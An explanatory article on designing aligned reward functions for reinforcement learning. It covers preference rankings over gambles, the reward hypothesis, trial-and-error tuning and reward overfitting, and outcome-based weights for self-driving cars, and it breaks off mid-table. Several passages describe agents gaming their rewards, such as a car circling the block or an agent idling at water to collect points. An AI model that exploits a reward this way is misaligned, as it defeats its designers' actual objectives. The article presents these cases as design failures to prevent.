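# How to design reward functions for reinforcement learning agents with alignment checks built in

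## What does it mean for a reward function to be aligned?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and feedback. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, for what happened. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the reward. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. In each case somebody had to supply the reward function, which turns events into numbers and is the only part of the training that specifies what the agent should achieve.

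Consider a self-driving car with one trip to make. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action (steer, brake, stay where it is) in each situation. A complete sequence of situations and actions, such as a whole drive, is a *trajectory*. The *reward function* gives the car a number after each step, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is the *return*. Suppose the car receives 10 on reaching its destination, -50 on crashing and 0 at every other step. A successful trip then has a return of 10, a day spent parked 0, and a trip that ends in a crash -50. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin whose group has produced much of the work on reward design, uses these returns in his 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*.

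Many tasks also have a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The return of a trajectory τ is then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and T is the last step. With γ = 1 this is the plain sum. Anything lower shrinks distant rewards, sometimes by enough to change which behaviour comes out ahead. Set γ to 0.99 and let the trip take 100 steps. The 10 for arriving is now worth about 3.7 at the outset, a crash on the tenth step counts for about -46, and a crash on the last step counts for only about -18. Nobody asked for early crashes to be worse than late ones; that came in with the discount factor. So the discount factor is part of the statement of the task, just as the rewards are. The car in what follows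 has no discounting.

Traffic varies, and a policy may act partly at random, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different days. The policy's *expected return* is the average return of these trajectories, weighted by how probable each one is. Reinforcement learning algorithms search for a policy that maximizes this average.

### Reward functions as rankings

Knox suggests thinking of the reward function and discount factor together as a ranking of every policy and trajectory. Learning plays no part in this view. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turn it into a definition in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. One trajectory ranks at least as high as another exactly when its return is at least as large. The same rule applies, using expected return, to gambles over trajectories, which are sets of possible trajectories with a probability for each. The paper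 compares only trajectories and gambles with the same starting conditions, which is sensible because a car that starts one street from its destination has an easier job than one that starts across town.

People also rank outcomes, and everyone with a stake in the car would put arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing. Knox defines a reward function as perfectly aligned when its ranking of outcomes, including gambles between them, matches the human stakeholder's.

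On the three plain outcomes the car's reward function passes, because 10 is more than 0 and 0 is more than -50. Now take a policy that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 9 - 5 = 4.$$

If a reward function returns 10 for a successful trip, -50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, it ranks a car that crashes on every tenth trip above a car that never leaves the kerb. An algorithm that maximises expected return will choose the crashing car if those are the only two policies available. Hardly any passenger would agree with that ranking. For parking to rank higher, a crash would have to return less than -90. With the crash at -50, any policy that crashes on fewer than one trip in six beats parking. The success rate at which the two tie, five in six, is called the *indifference point*.

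Sets of returns that put the three outcomes in the same order can rank gambles differently. Returns of 10, 0 and -1,000 for arriving, parking and crashing give the same order as 10, 0 and -50, but they lower the expected return of the 90/10 gamble to -91, far below parking. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how gambles rank, so 100, 0 and -500 rank every gamble as 10, 0 and -50 do. The ranking depends on how far crashing is below parking relative to how far arriving is above it, and a designer can find that ratio only by asking about risk. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes nothing if all trajectories have the same length, as Knox points out, but it can change the ranking if their lengths differ. A bonus of 1 per step would give a car that sits parked for 1,000 steps a higher return than one that arrives in 100.

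Some definitions of "aligned" are less strict. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, require a reward function to reflect the intended preferences over trajectories. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, call a reward function human-aligned if, for every pair in a finite set judged by a person, it gives the preferred trajectory the higher return. If those pairs compare only single drives, the car's reward function with a crash at -50 is aligned by both standards. That seems too lenient, because no policy on a real road guarantees a particular outcome.

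Another approach looks only at the top of the ranking and calls a reward function aligned if the best policy under it is the right one. Muslimani and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is too narrow, because an agent that learns on the job behaves suboptimally much of the time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues make a similar point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), using a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is just to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking into the fire and standing still are both failures, and the task description gives no way to tell them apart. Similarly, in the car example, the best conceivable policy arrives safely every time whether the crash penalty is -50 or -1,000. The two penalties lead to different behavior only when perfect driving is out of reach.

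The stricter standard covers infinitely many gambles, so in practice designers have to estimate agreement from a sample. It also depends on stakeholders having a settled ranking. When stakeholders disagree, there is no single ranking to match, and Knox applies his basic check only to comparisons on which they all agree.

### Wants, rewards and behaviour

It helps to separate what the stakeholders want, how the reward function ranks outcomes, and what the trained policy does, because people tend to blame "the reward" when a trained agent does something bad. Abel and colleagues describe the step from wants to rewards using Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent. Alice has to decide what the task is, then find a reward function that conveys it to Bob. She can fail at the second part even if she knows exactly what she wants, and misalignment, as defined above, is a failure of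 that part. Knox calls success at it *outer alignment*, a term from AI safety, meaning that the optimiser was given the right problem, whatever solution it finds.

An agent can fail to learn even when its reward function is aligned. Suppose a crash scores -1,000 and the algorithm never discovers how to pull out of the parking space. The stakeholders want trips and the reward function ranks trips highest, so rewriting the rewards would not address the problem. A misaligned reward function can also produce good behaviour, which is more dangerous because the flaw can go unnoticed. A car trained with a crash at -50 may drive flawlessly in a quiet simulator. The flaw appears later, on harder roads, when the best policy that training can find crashes now and then and still scores better than parking. Good behaviour in one setting is therefore rather weak evidence that the reward function is sound.

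A *proxy reward* is a reward function used in place of an objective that nobody has written down exactly. Most hand-written reward functions are proxies, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats them as proxies that a person specifies, reinforcement learning optimises, and the person corrects by hand if the resulting policy misbehaves. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the designer's objective, such as a car rewarded per kilometre circling the block all day. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of reward hacking.

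### Can a reward function express any goal?

All this assumes that some reward function matches what the stakeholders want. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, one always does, because any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as preferences over gambles on histories, and prove that a reward function depending only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Abel and colleagues had already proved that for some tasks, no such reward function exists.

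Four of the axioms are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for rational choice under risk:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, people prefer one or are indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: a preference between two gambles survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.
- *Continuity*: if arriving beats parking and parking beats crashing, some mixture of arriving and crashing is exactly as good as parking.

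Together, the first four axioms guarantee that a single number for each history can represent the preferences. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, allows that number to be split into step-by-step rewards. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between their values by that step's discount factor, but can never reverse which history is preferred.

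Independence rules out a hard cap on risk, which designers often want. Suppose the stakeholders want as many completed trips as possible, provided that the car crashes on no more than 1% of them. Policy A completes half its trips, stays parked for the rest and never crashes. Policy B completes 98% and crashes on 2%, so it breaks the cap and A is better. Now suppose a coin is tossed before each trip and the car stays parked on tails. A completes 25% of trips with no crashes, while B completes 49% and crashes on 1%, which is within the cap, so B is better. The preference has flipped even though both policies were mixed with the same alternative, staying parked. No reward function can reproduce this reversal, of which Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example. A designer who wants such a cap has to keep it as a separate constraint or use a penalty that only approximates it.

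Abel and colleagues' examples fail for a different reason. One task is to walk across a grid in any one direction without changing course. If the description of the agent's situation includes only its position, no reward function makes exactly the four acceptable policies best, because whether a step north is right depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to the fifth axiom and note that a richer description of the situation can repair them. In this example, the description would need to include the direction of the first step. Such tasks are not confined to contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, the share that a reward function could express was below 100% in nearly every setting they tried. They also give algorithms that, for a finite environment, find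 a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. Finally, they show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them, which is a difficulty for anyone who trains an agent in one environment and deploys it in another.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions the assumption of completeness, which is that any two outcomes can be compared. Accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts are incomparable, as some people would say a passenger's time and a pedestrian's safety are. For most engineering tasks, these limits seem less pressing than the ordinary difficulty of finding the right numbers, and the theory gives little help with that.

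### The state of practice

Knox opened the part of his lecture on designing aligned rewards with a slide that read, "There are no best practices! (Well, not yet.)" He then sketched what such practices might look like and included validated practices in his list of projects for the field. Validating a procedure would presumably mean showing that designers who follow it end up with better rewards than designers who do not, on tasks and learning algorithms that its inventors did not pick.

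As of October 2026, nobody appears to have claimed that. In January, Muslimani, Du and colleagues wrote that best practices for reward design had received relatively little attention and that most practitioners still worked by trial and error. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) offers a four-step guide that starts with the strongest correctness check the task provides, but it is based on a survey of published systems and covers only one field. In August, Shi and Knox set out a complete procedure, from task description to final weights. They provide algorithms and mathematical guarantees but report no experiments, and they hope the framework will be a foundation for further work.

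In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) ran experiments on simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. The preferences came from a known reward function or a language model, not from human stakeholders. Studies with people exist but are small. Muslimani and colleagues (2025, 2026) ran two studies, each with 11 practitioners, to test whether an alignment score helps a designer. In the first, participants chose between finished reward functions for a toy task, and in the second, they tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander.

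## How are reward functions designed today, and what goes wrong?

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch the agent, and change the reward function if they dislike what they see. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls this *trial-and-error reward design*. For a self-driving car, a first attempt might give 1 for every block of progress and -10 for a crash. Suppose the trained car tailgates. The designer adds a penalty for small gaps, but the retrained car hangs back and never merges, so the designer halves the penalty and trains again. This continues until the driving looks acceptable. Software built on language models can now run the same loop, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems.

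Nearly all the designers whom researchers have surveyed used trial and error. Knox and colleagues contacted researchers who had published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and 8 described how they had designed their reward function. All 8 had written a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. Both samples are small and include only people who chose to answer, but the results are so lopsided that a bigger survey would probably not overturn them.

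In the same survey, seven designers said they had changed the reward function because the agent was exploiting a loophole, and 13 because learning had stalled at a poor level. Closing a loophole corrects the definition of the task, while changes for a stalled agent are meant to help it learn. A designer who makes both kinds of change to the same function can easily lose track of what the task was.

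### Reward overfitting

Knox and colleagues object to the loop on principle because the reward function defines the problem, and designers should not change a problem to suit one candidate solution. They also worry that a reward function tuned with one algorithm, one set of hyperparameters and one training length will then be used under other conditions, where its effects are unknown. Even the final run may count as new conditions, since designers probably train the finished agent for longer than the trial versions.

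*Reward overfitting* is the name for a reward function that works only with the algorithm, settings or environment on which somebody tuned it. Booth and colleagues define it by comparison. Let M(r, D) be the average score of policies trained on reward function r in a set of conditions D, where the score is the *task metric*, the measure by which designers judge a trained policy. A reward function r₁ is overfitted to a narrow set of conditions D₁ if some alternative r₂ exists for which

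$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D),$$

where D is the wider range of conditions that matter.

Overfitting can also mislead researchers studying algorithms. Suppose an engineer tunes the car's reward function using an algorithm with a new component, then removes the component to see whether it helped. If performance drops, the component may have been useful, or the reward function may have suited only the version that had it. The engineer cannot tell which from this experiment.

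### The Hungry-Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues tested how much the conditions matter in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with some walls between them. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water relieves thirst, which then returns with 10% probability at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good policy is to go to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise.

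A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty. The task metric, written as a reward function, is [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth and colleagues built thousands of these functions from nine values between -1 and 1, removed those that plainly favour standing at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every situation. Then they changed either the discount factor γ or the learning rate α, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates, and trained again. The score was the total number of fed steps over all 2,000 training episodes, so slow learning also lowered it.

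In a second experiment, they compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, PPO and A2C. These algorithms train more slowly, so the experiment was limited to 107 reward functions, all of which were written by participants in their study of designers and were sound in easy versions of the grid.

For each pair of conditions they ranked the reward functions by score and compared the two rankings with *Kendall's tau*. If C is the number of pairs of reward functions that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

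$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings -1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The version in the paper also corrects for ties.

| Conditions compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
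| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | -0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | -0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | -0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | -0.06 |

A tau of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another at γ = 0.99, it also beats it at γ = 0.8 about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. PPO and A2C, the algorithms that agree most, rank about five in eight pairs of reward functions the same way. The difference is starker for some individual functions, such as [-1, -1, -1, 0.1], which averaged about 12,600 fed steps at γ = 0.99 and about 94,300 at γ = 0.8, over 1,000 runs at each setting.

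These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Changing γ also changes the task, and at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away keeps only about a thousandth of its value, so some changes in ranking are expected. Chance also affects the rankings. With DDQN, the reward function [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 fed steps over its first ten runs but only about 139,000 over thirty more. None of the ten comparisons is between two batches of runs under the same conditions, which would have shown how much of the change in rankings is noise.

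The reward function that won at γ = 0.99, [-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5], also did well at lower values of γ. In retests of 1,000 runs, it did about as well at γ = 0.5 as the function that had come first there, and clearly better at γ = 0.8 than the winner there. It is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, neither change affects how policies rank. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was [0, 0, 1, 1] itself. The task metric did not win everywhere (at the higher learning rate another function beat it comfortably), but it seems a safer starting point than the table alone would suggest.

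Hungry-Thirsty is a single toy environment, but there is some support from elsewhere. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that an algorithm's settings and its reward function often depend on each other, so a designer cannot get the best out of either without suitable values for the other.

### Thirty designers at work

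Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants came from four American universities, and most were doctoral students. "Expert" is a slightly generous label, since anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and those with the ten best agents received a cash bonus. The first 12 worked on a 6×6 grid, but people were having trouble with it, so the rest worked on a 4×4 grid.

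All but two participants tried more than one reward function, and the average was 4.1. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, yet 97% of participants added rewards for intermediate steps such as quenching thirst.

The researchers first checked whether each submitted reward function specified the right task, separately from whether an agent could learn from it. They computed the best policy under the participant's reward function and discount factor, and compared its task score with that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so even a perfect learner would do the wrong thing under the reward functions from the other 16 participants (53%).

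Participant 23's reward function, [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], passed in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. It gives 0.5 for every step the agent spends hungry but not thirsty, which the agent can collect indefinitely by standing at the water and drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the worst case on the small grid, an uninterrupted trip takes nine steps at 0.5, about ten steps of eating at 1 before thirst returns, and nine steps back at -0.05. Without discounting, that adds up to about 14 over 28 steps, the same as drinking for 28 steps. But on roughly 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back, so on average it does better by staying at the water. If the food is three steps away, an uninterrupted trip earns about 11.4 in 16 steps, compared with 8 for drinking, and the best policy is to go and eat.

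Most of these errors had a common cause. While thinking aloud, 83% of participants ranked the four situations by desirability and assigned rewards to match, without adding up what an agent would collect over an episode. One said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Only 30% mentioned accumulation. One of them, Participant 23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a function containing that reward. The same habit would be dangerous when designing rewards for a self-driving car. If a designer gives the car 1 for each step of driving, 0 for being parked and -50 for a crash, the ranking is sensible, but a car that drives for 60 steps and then crashes gets a total reward of 10, while one that stays parked gets 0.

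More manual tuning may not be enough to fix this. In the lunar lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, the five practitioners who worked without an alignment score could see the return of every example landing and compare it with an expert's preferences. They adjusted their reward weights about 50 times on average. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. One complete success and four complete failures would produce those figures.

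### How a designer ends up with the worse reward

Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting and found it in 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained new agents on every function a participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings that the researchers chose. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, a rejected function beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes.

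The threshold is only four fed steps per episode, and a participant who rejected several functions, each scored under three algorithms, has many chances to cross it by luck in a single batch of runs. When the researchers instead averaged each function's score over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. The lower figure seems the better estimate of how often designers discard a reward function that is better overall.

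In the most striking case, Participant 20 tried [-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1] but eventually submitted [-5, 15, 5, 100]. DDQN agents trained on the first reward function were fed for an average of 138,092 steps over training, or about 28 per episode. Agents trained on the second were fed for an average of 1,031 steps, or about one step in every five episodes.

Dividing the submitted function by 100, though, gives [-0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the function it replaced, so the two describe fairly similar tasks and differ mainly in scale. DDQN trains a neural network to predict returns, so rewards a hundred times larger can produce errors a hundred times larger, which may make previously stable updates unstable. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate could prevent an agent from settling on a policy in time, although they did not isolate the cause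 in this case. Another participant reasoned that the scaling factor should be very large because food would be rare, which sounds plausible but doesn't account for how a given algorithm handles large rewards.

Participant 20 may never have seen the score of 1,031, because it comes from the researchers' retest after the original session. The submitted function was also among those whose scores differed most between PPO and A2C, so a designer using the better-suited algorithm would have had good reason to prefer that function. Luck could also have made it look better, because the food and water moved to new random corners each time a participant trained an agent. A poor reward function tried once on an easy layout could outscore a good one tried once on a hard layout.

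### When trial and error is legitimate

Trial and error does catch gross failures. Knox and colleagues reviewed published driving rewards and found no catastrophic loopholes, and they suggest that trial and error had already removed them. If a car circles the block to collect reward, the designer can see it after one training run. Rare failures are harder to spot. If a policy crashes on one trip in 500, a designer who watches 100 trips has about an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

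Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error, one of which is tuning a *shaping reward*, extra reward added to make learning easier rather than to measure success. A shaping reward is part of the solution, like the learning rate, so a designer may adjust it to suit the algorithm as long as the reward function that defines the task stays fixed. Booth and colleagues accordingly advise designers to define the reward function twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm. On this view, the finding by Dierkes and colleagues is a reason to tune the second version together with the algorithm's other settings, but not to change the first.

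The other legitimate use is learning what the stakeholders want, since people often recognise bad driving only when they see it. Suppose the trained car arrives quickly and safely but brakes so hard at every junction that passengers feel sick, and the designer had never thought about comfort. Adding a penalty for hard braking then corrects the definition of the task, provided the penalty measures the comfort the designer had overlooked. A useful test is whether the designer would make the same change if a different algorithm had produced the behaviour. The braking penalty passes this test, but doubling the reward for arriving because PPO stalled at the first junction fails it, so any such boost should go into the shaping reward.

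## How can a task be turned into a reward function that measures outcomes?

Instead of adjusting rewards until an agent behaves, a designer can start from the outcomes the stakeholders care about and write the reward function before training anything. Knox sketches a procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the simplest set of outcome variables that separates the different degrees of success and failure. For each variable, find a per-step version that adds up to its value over the whole trajectory.
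2. Combine the variables in a formula with adjustable weights, starting with a weighted sum.
3. Tune the weights until the formula ranks outcomes, including gambles, as the stakeholders do.
4. Evaluate the result.

This process is also a loop, because the designer may learn something at any point and go back a step. But the first three steps don't need a trained agent.

Take the car that can arrive, stay parked or crash. The simplest variable would be whether the car arrived without crashing, but it gives parking and crashing the same score of 0. Two variables are enough: A, which is 1 if the car arrives, and C, which is 1 if it crashes. The per-step version of each is a reward on the step when the event happens, and the return is $w_A A - w_C C$. That leaves the ratio of the weights, and one question settles it: how often would the car have to crash before the stakeholders would rather it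 stayed parked? If they say one trip in 100,000, and arriving is worth 10, a crash has to cost

$$10 \times \frac{0.99999}{0.00001} = 999{,}990.$$

The earlier guess of 50 was too small by a factor of about 20,000.

### A return that people can read

Knox also recommends choosing rewards so that the return has a plain meaning. His example is a grid world in which the agent should reach a goal cell in the shortest average time, with no discounting. With a reward of -1 per step, the expected return is the negative of the average time. In a board game, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise makes the expected return equal to the probability of winning. Anyone can judge whether these quantities are what they want to optimize.

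Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by giving 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return then counts the steps towards the goal, so an agent can increase it by backing away and approaching again. On an open grid where every move changes the distance by one, a path that starts d steps from the goal and arrives after T steps contains (T + d)/2 steps towards the goal and (T - d)/2 away from it. With d = 5, the returns are as follows.

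| Reward | Arrives in 5 steps | Arrives in 25 steps | Paces back and forth for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 per step | -5 | -25 | -1,000 |
| 1 towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 5 | 15 | 500 |
| 0 towards the goal, -1 otherwise | 0 | -10 | -500 |

The second reward function ranks the three paths in reverse order, and the best policy under it never reaches the goal. The third ranks them correctly, but only while the designer is right about which moves lead to the goal. If the goal moves, or the designer has misread the map, the agent loses reward for going the right way. With a reward of -1 per step, the designer doesn't need to know the way. Knox and colleagues condense the advice of two standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

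Discounting makes a return harder to interpret. Knox notes that driving software often works in steps of a tenth of a second, so with γ = 0.99 a reward keeps only 10% of its value after 23 seconds. The return of a half-hour trip then no longer measures anything a passenger would recognise. He advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends.

### Choosing variables for a real car

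A real car needs more than A and C. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the outside world, from pedestrians to the climate. Official measures cover little of this. California requires developers to report how many miles their cars travel per disengagement, when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. People also calculate miles per collision from the state's accident reports. Each measure covers distance and one kind of failure. A cautious safety driver causes more disengagements but prevents more collisions, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

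There are also many stakeholders, including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the route. Their preferences differ between regions, as driving cultures do, so one reward function may not suit every place. Knox and colleagues suggest either writing several reward functions or giving the car information about its context so that a single function can account for it.

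Shi and Knox have the designer turn a long list of wishes into a short list of variables by asking why each wish matters. Stakeholders may want the car to avoid traffic and roadworks because that saves time, and to avoid tolls and save fuel because that saves money. They may want it to drive safely and smoothly because that means fewer collisions and less discomfort. This reduces six wishes to four objectives, and the designer then looks for a way to measure each, such as seconds, dollars or a satisfaction score.

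Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This seems a poor measure, since an emergency stop that saves a cyclist could score worse than knocking the cyclist over at low speed. They recommend using several variables when an agent could exploit one, and a count of collisions would be an obvious addition here. A peak is also awkward for Knox's first step, because the biggest jolt of a trip is not a sum over time steps. The designer can solve this by penalizing the car, at each time step, for any amount by which the current jolt exceeds the previous biggest. These penalties add up to the peak, but the agent's description of its situation must then include the biggest jolt so far.

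Shi and Knox also propose a way to drop overlapping variables. The designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each variable a cost. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the lowest-cost selection that covers everything on the stakeholders' list. For example, suppose hard braking is the only cause of both discomfort and brake wear. If measuring hard braking costs 1, a passenger survey costs 5 and a brake inspection costs 3, selecting hard braking covers both outcomes for 1 instead of 8.

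This rule can select variables that aren't outcomes. The variables with no cause in the graph always cover everything between them, so if the graph includes the pedals and the steering wheel, and measuring them costs little, the algorithm may select them. The reward function would then reward driving technique. Shi and Knox allow the cost to reflect a variable's quality as well as the expense of measuring it, so a designer can assign a high cost to poor stand-ins. But the selection then depends on the designer's judgement about costs, which the algorithm does not guide.

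### Outcomes that resist measurement

When Knox and colleagues tried to define three of their eight attributes precisely, they ran into trouble with all of them. Progress looks easiest. If $d_t$ is the length of the route that remains after step t, the car can receive

$$\frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

at each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. But a car that always stops exactly halfway then has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, as most commuters probably would. Rewarding arrival alone goes too far the other way, since being dropped one street short is nearly as good as arriving. What a passenger loses also depends on the errand: a drop-off far from the pharmacy matters more to somebody who needs urgent medicine than to somebody who wants a snack.

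Obeying the law is harder to define because penalties come as fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and don't account for harm to other people. A designer would also need the traffic law of every region in a form that software can use. Passenger experience has no agreed definition. A driver who brakes later than the passenger would have can frighten them on a safe trip, and a collision count would not include that. Surveys could detect it, but self-reports are somewhat biased, and few people want to fill in a form after every ride. Repeat bookings may be better evidence.

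Knox lists outcomes that people value but the learning system cannot measure as an open research problem. A reward function that omits such an outcome treats it as worthless, so the designer at least needs to know which outcomes are missing.

### Setting the weights

Knox advises designers to start with a weighted sum and "stubbornly try to make it work" before turning to anything more complicated. Designers can still handle complications by building them into the variables. For example, if a trip succeeds only when the car arrives without a collision, no weighted sum of separate scores for arriving and avoiding a collision expresses that exactly, but a single variable for "arrived without a collision" does.

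Shi and Knox turn the tuning of the weights into a series of questions. Let x(τ) be the list of outcome values for trajectory τ, and w the list of weights, so that the return is $w^\top x(\tau)$. If a stakeholder prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the weights must satisfy

$$w^\top \big(x(\tau_1) - x(\tau_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

Each answer rules out every set of weights on the wrong side of this line. Suppose only minutes and dollars matter, and the designer is sure that saving ten minutes is worth between \$0 and \$16. The designer first asks a stakeholder to choose between a 30-minute trip with no toll and a 20-minute trip with an \$8 toll. If the stakeholder chooses the toll, saving ten minutes is worth at least \$8 to them, so the designer next asks about a \$12 toll. Ten questions narrow the range to less than two cents. With more variables, the method cuts through a region in several dimensions, and the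 number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. The designer makes up the trips to suit each question, so nobody has to find or film them.

Each question splits the weights that are still possible, so either answer leaves some of them, and the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as a strength, but it also means that a careless answer can make the method discard the right weights and continue towards the wrong ones without anyone noticing. Stakeholders do give careless answers, so a designer would be wise to repeat a few questions in different words and check whether the answers stay the same.

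Designers have to set the weight on crashing by asking stakeholders about risk, such as whether they prefer a route that takes five minutes longer or one that adds a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. The same method works for these questions because, with a weighted sum, the expected return of a gamble depends only on the average values of its outcomes.

### Money as a common unit

Another way to set the weights is to express every attribute in the same unit, so the designer can add them up. Knox and colleagues propose using money. A drive's return would be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over all stakeholders, with outcomes such as comfort converted at the price people would pay for them. Designers already measure reward in money where profit is the goal, as in share trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy this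 way.

Government agencies use a *value of statistical life* to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation put it at \$11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs \$11.60, so a route that adds this risk to save the passenger \$5 worth of time is worse by \$6.60. If a completed trip is worth \$10 and the only danger is a crash that kills one person, the trip is worth taking only if the risk of that crash is below about one in 1.16 million.

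Having a source for the number is better than guessing, and anyone who objects to the weight on safety can dispute a published figure. But what people will pay depends partly on what they have, so a car that priced comfort and delay by willingness to pay would tend to favour richer passengers unless its designers used one set of prices for everybody. Pricing also doesn't help with outcomes that nobody has managed to measure, and people who think that some outcomes cannot be traded against each other will reject the method entirely.

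A designer who expects fuel prices to change can use *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which keeps the attributes separate during training and can leave the choice of weights until afterwards. The stakeholders still have to choose the weights before the car is deployed.

### Limits instead of penalties

Some requirements arrive as a limit with no price attached. A transport authority might allow one hard stop per trip on average without saying how many minutes of delay a hard stop is worth. To write this as a penalty, the designer has to invent an exchange rate. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the limit as it is:

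$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total for the k-th cost, such as hard stops, and $d_k$ is the limit on that total.

Consider a car with three driving styles to choose from in two cities.

| Style | Hard stops per trip | Minutes in city 1 | Minutes in city 2 |
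|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Steady | 1 | 24 | 30 |
| Crawling | 0 | 40 | 40 |

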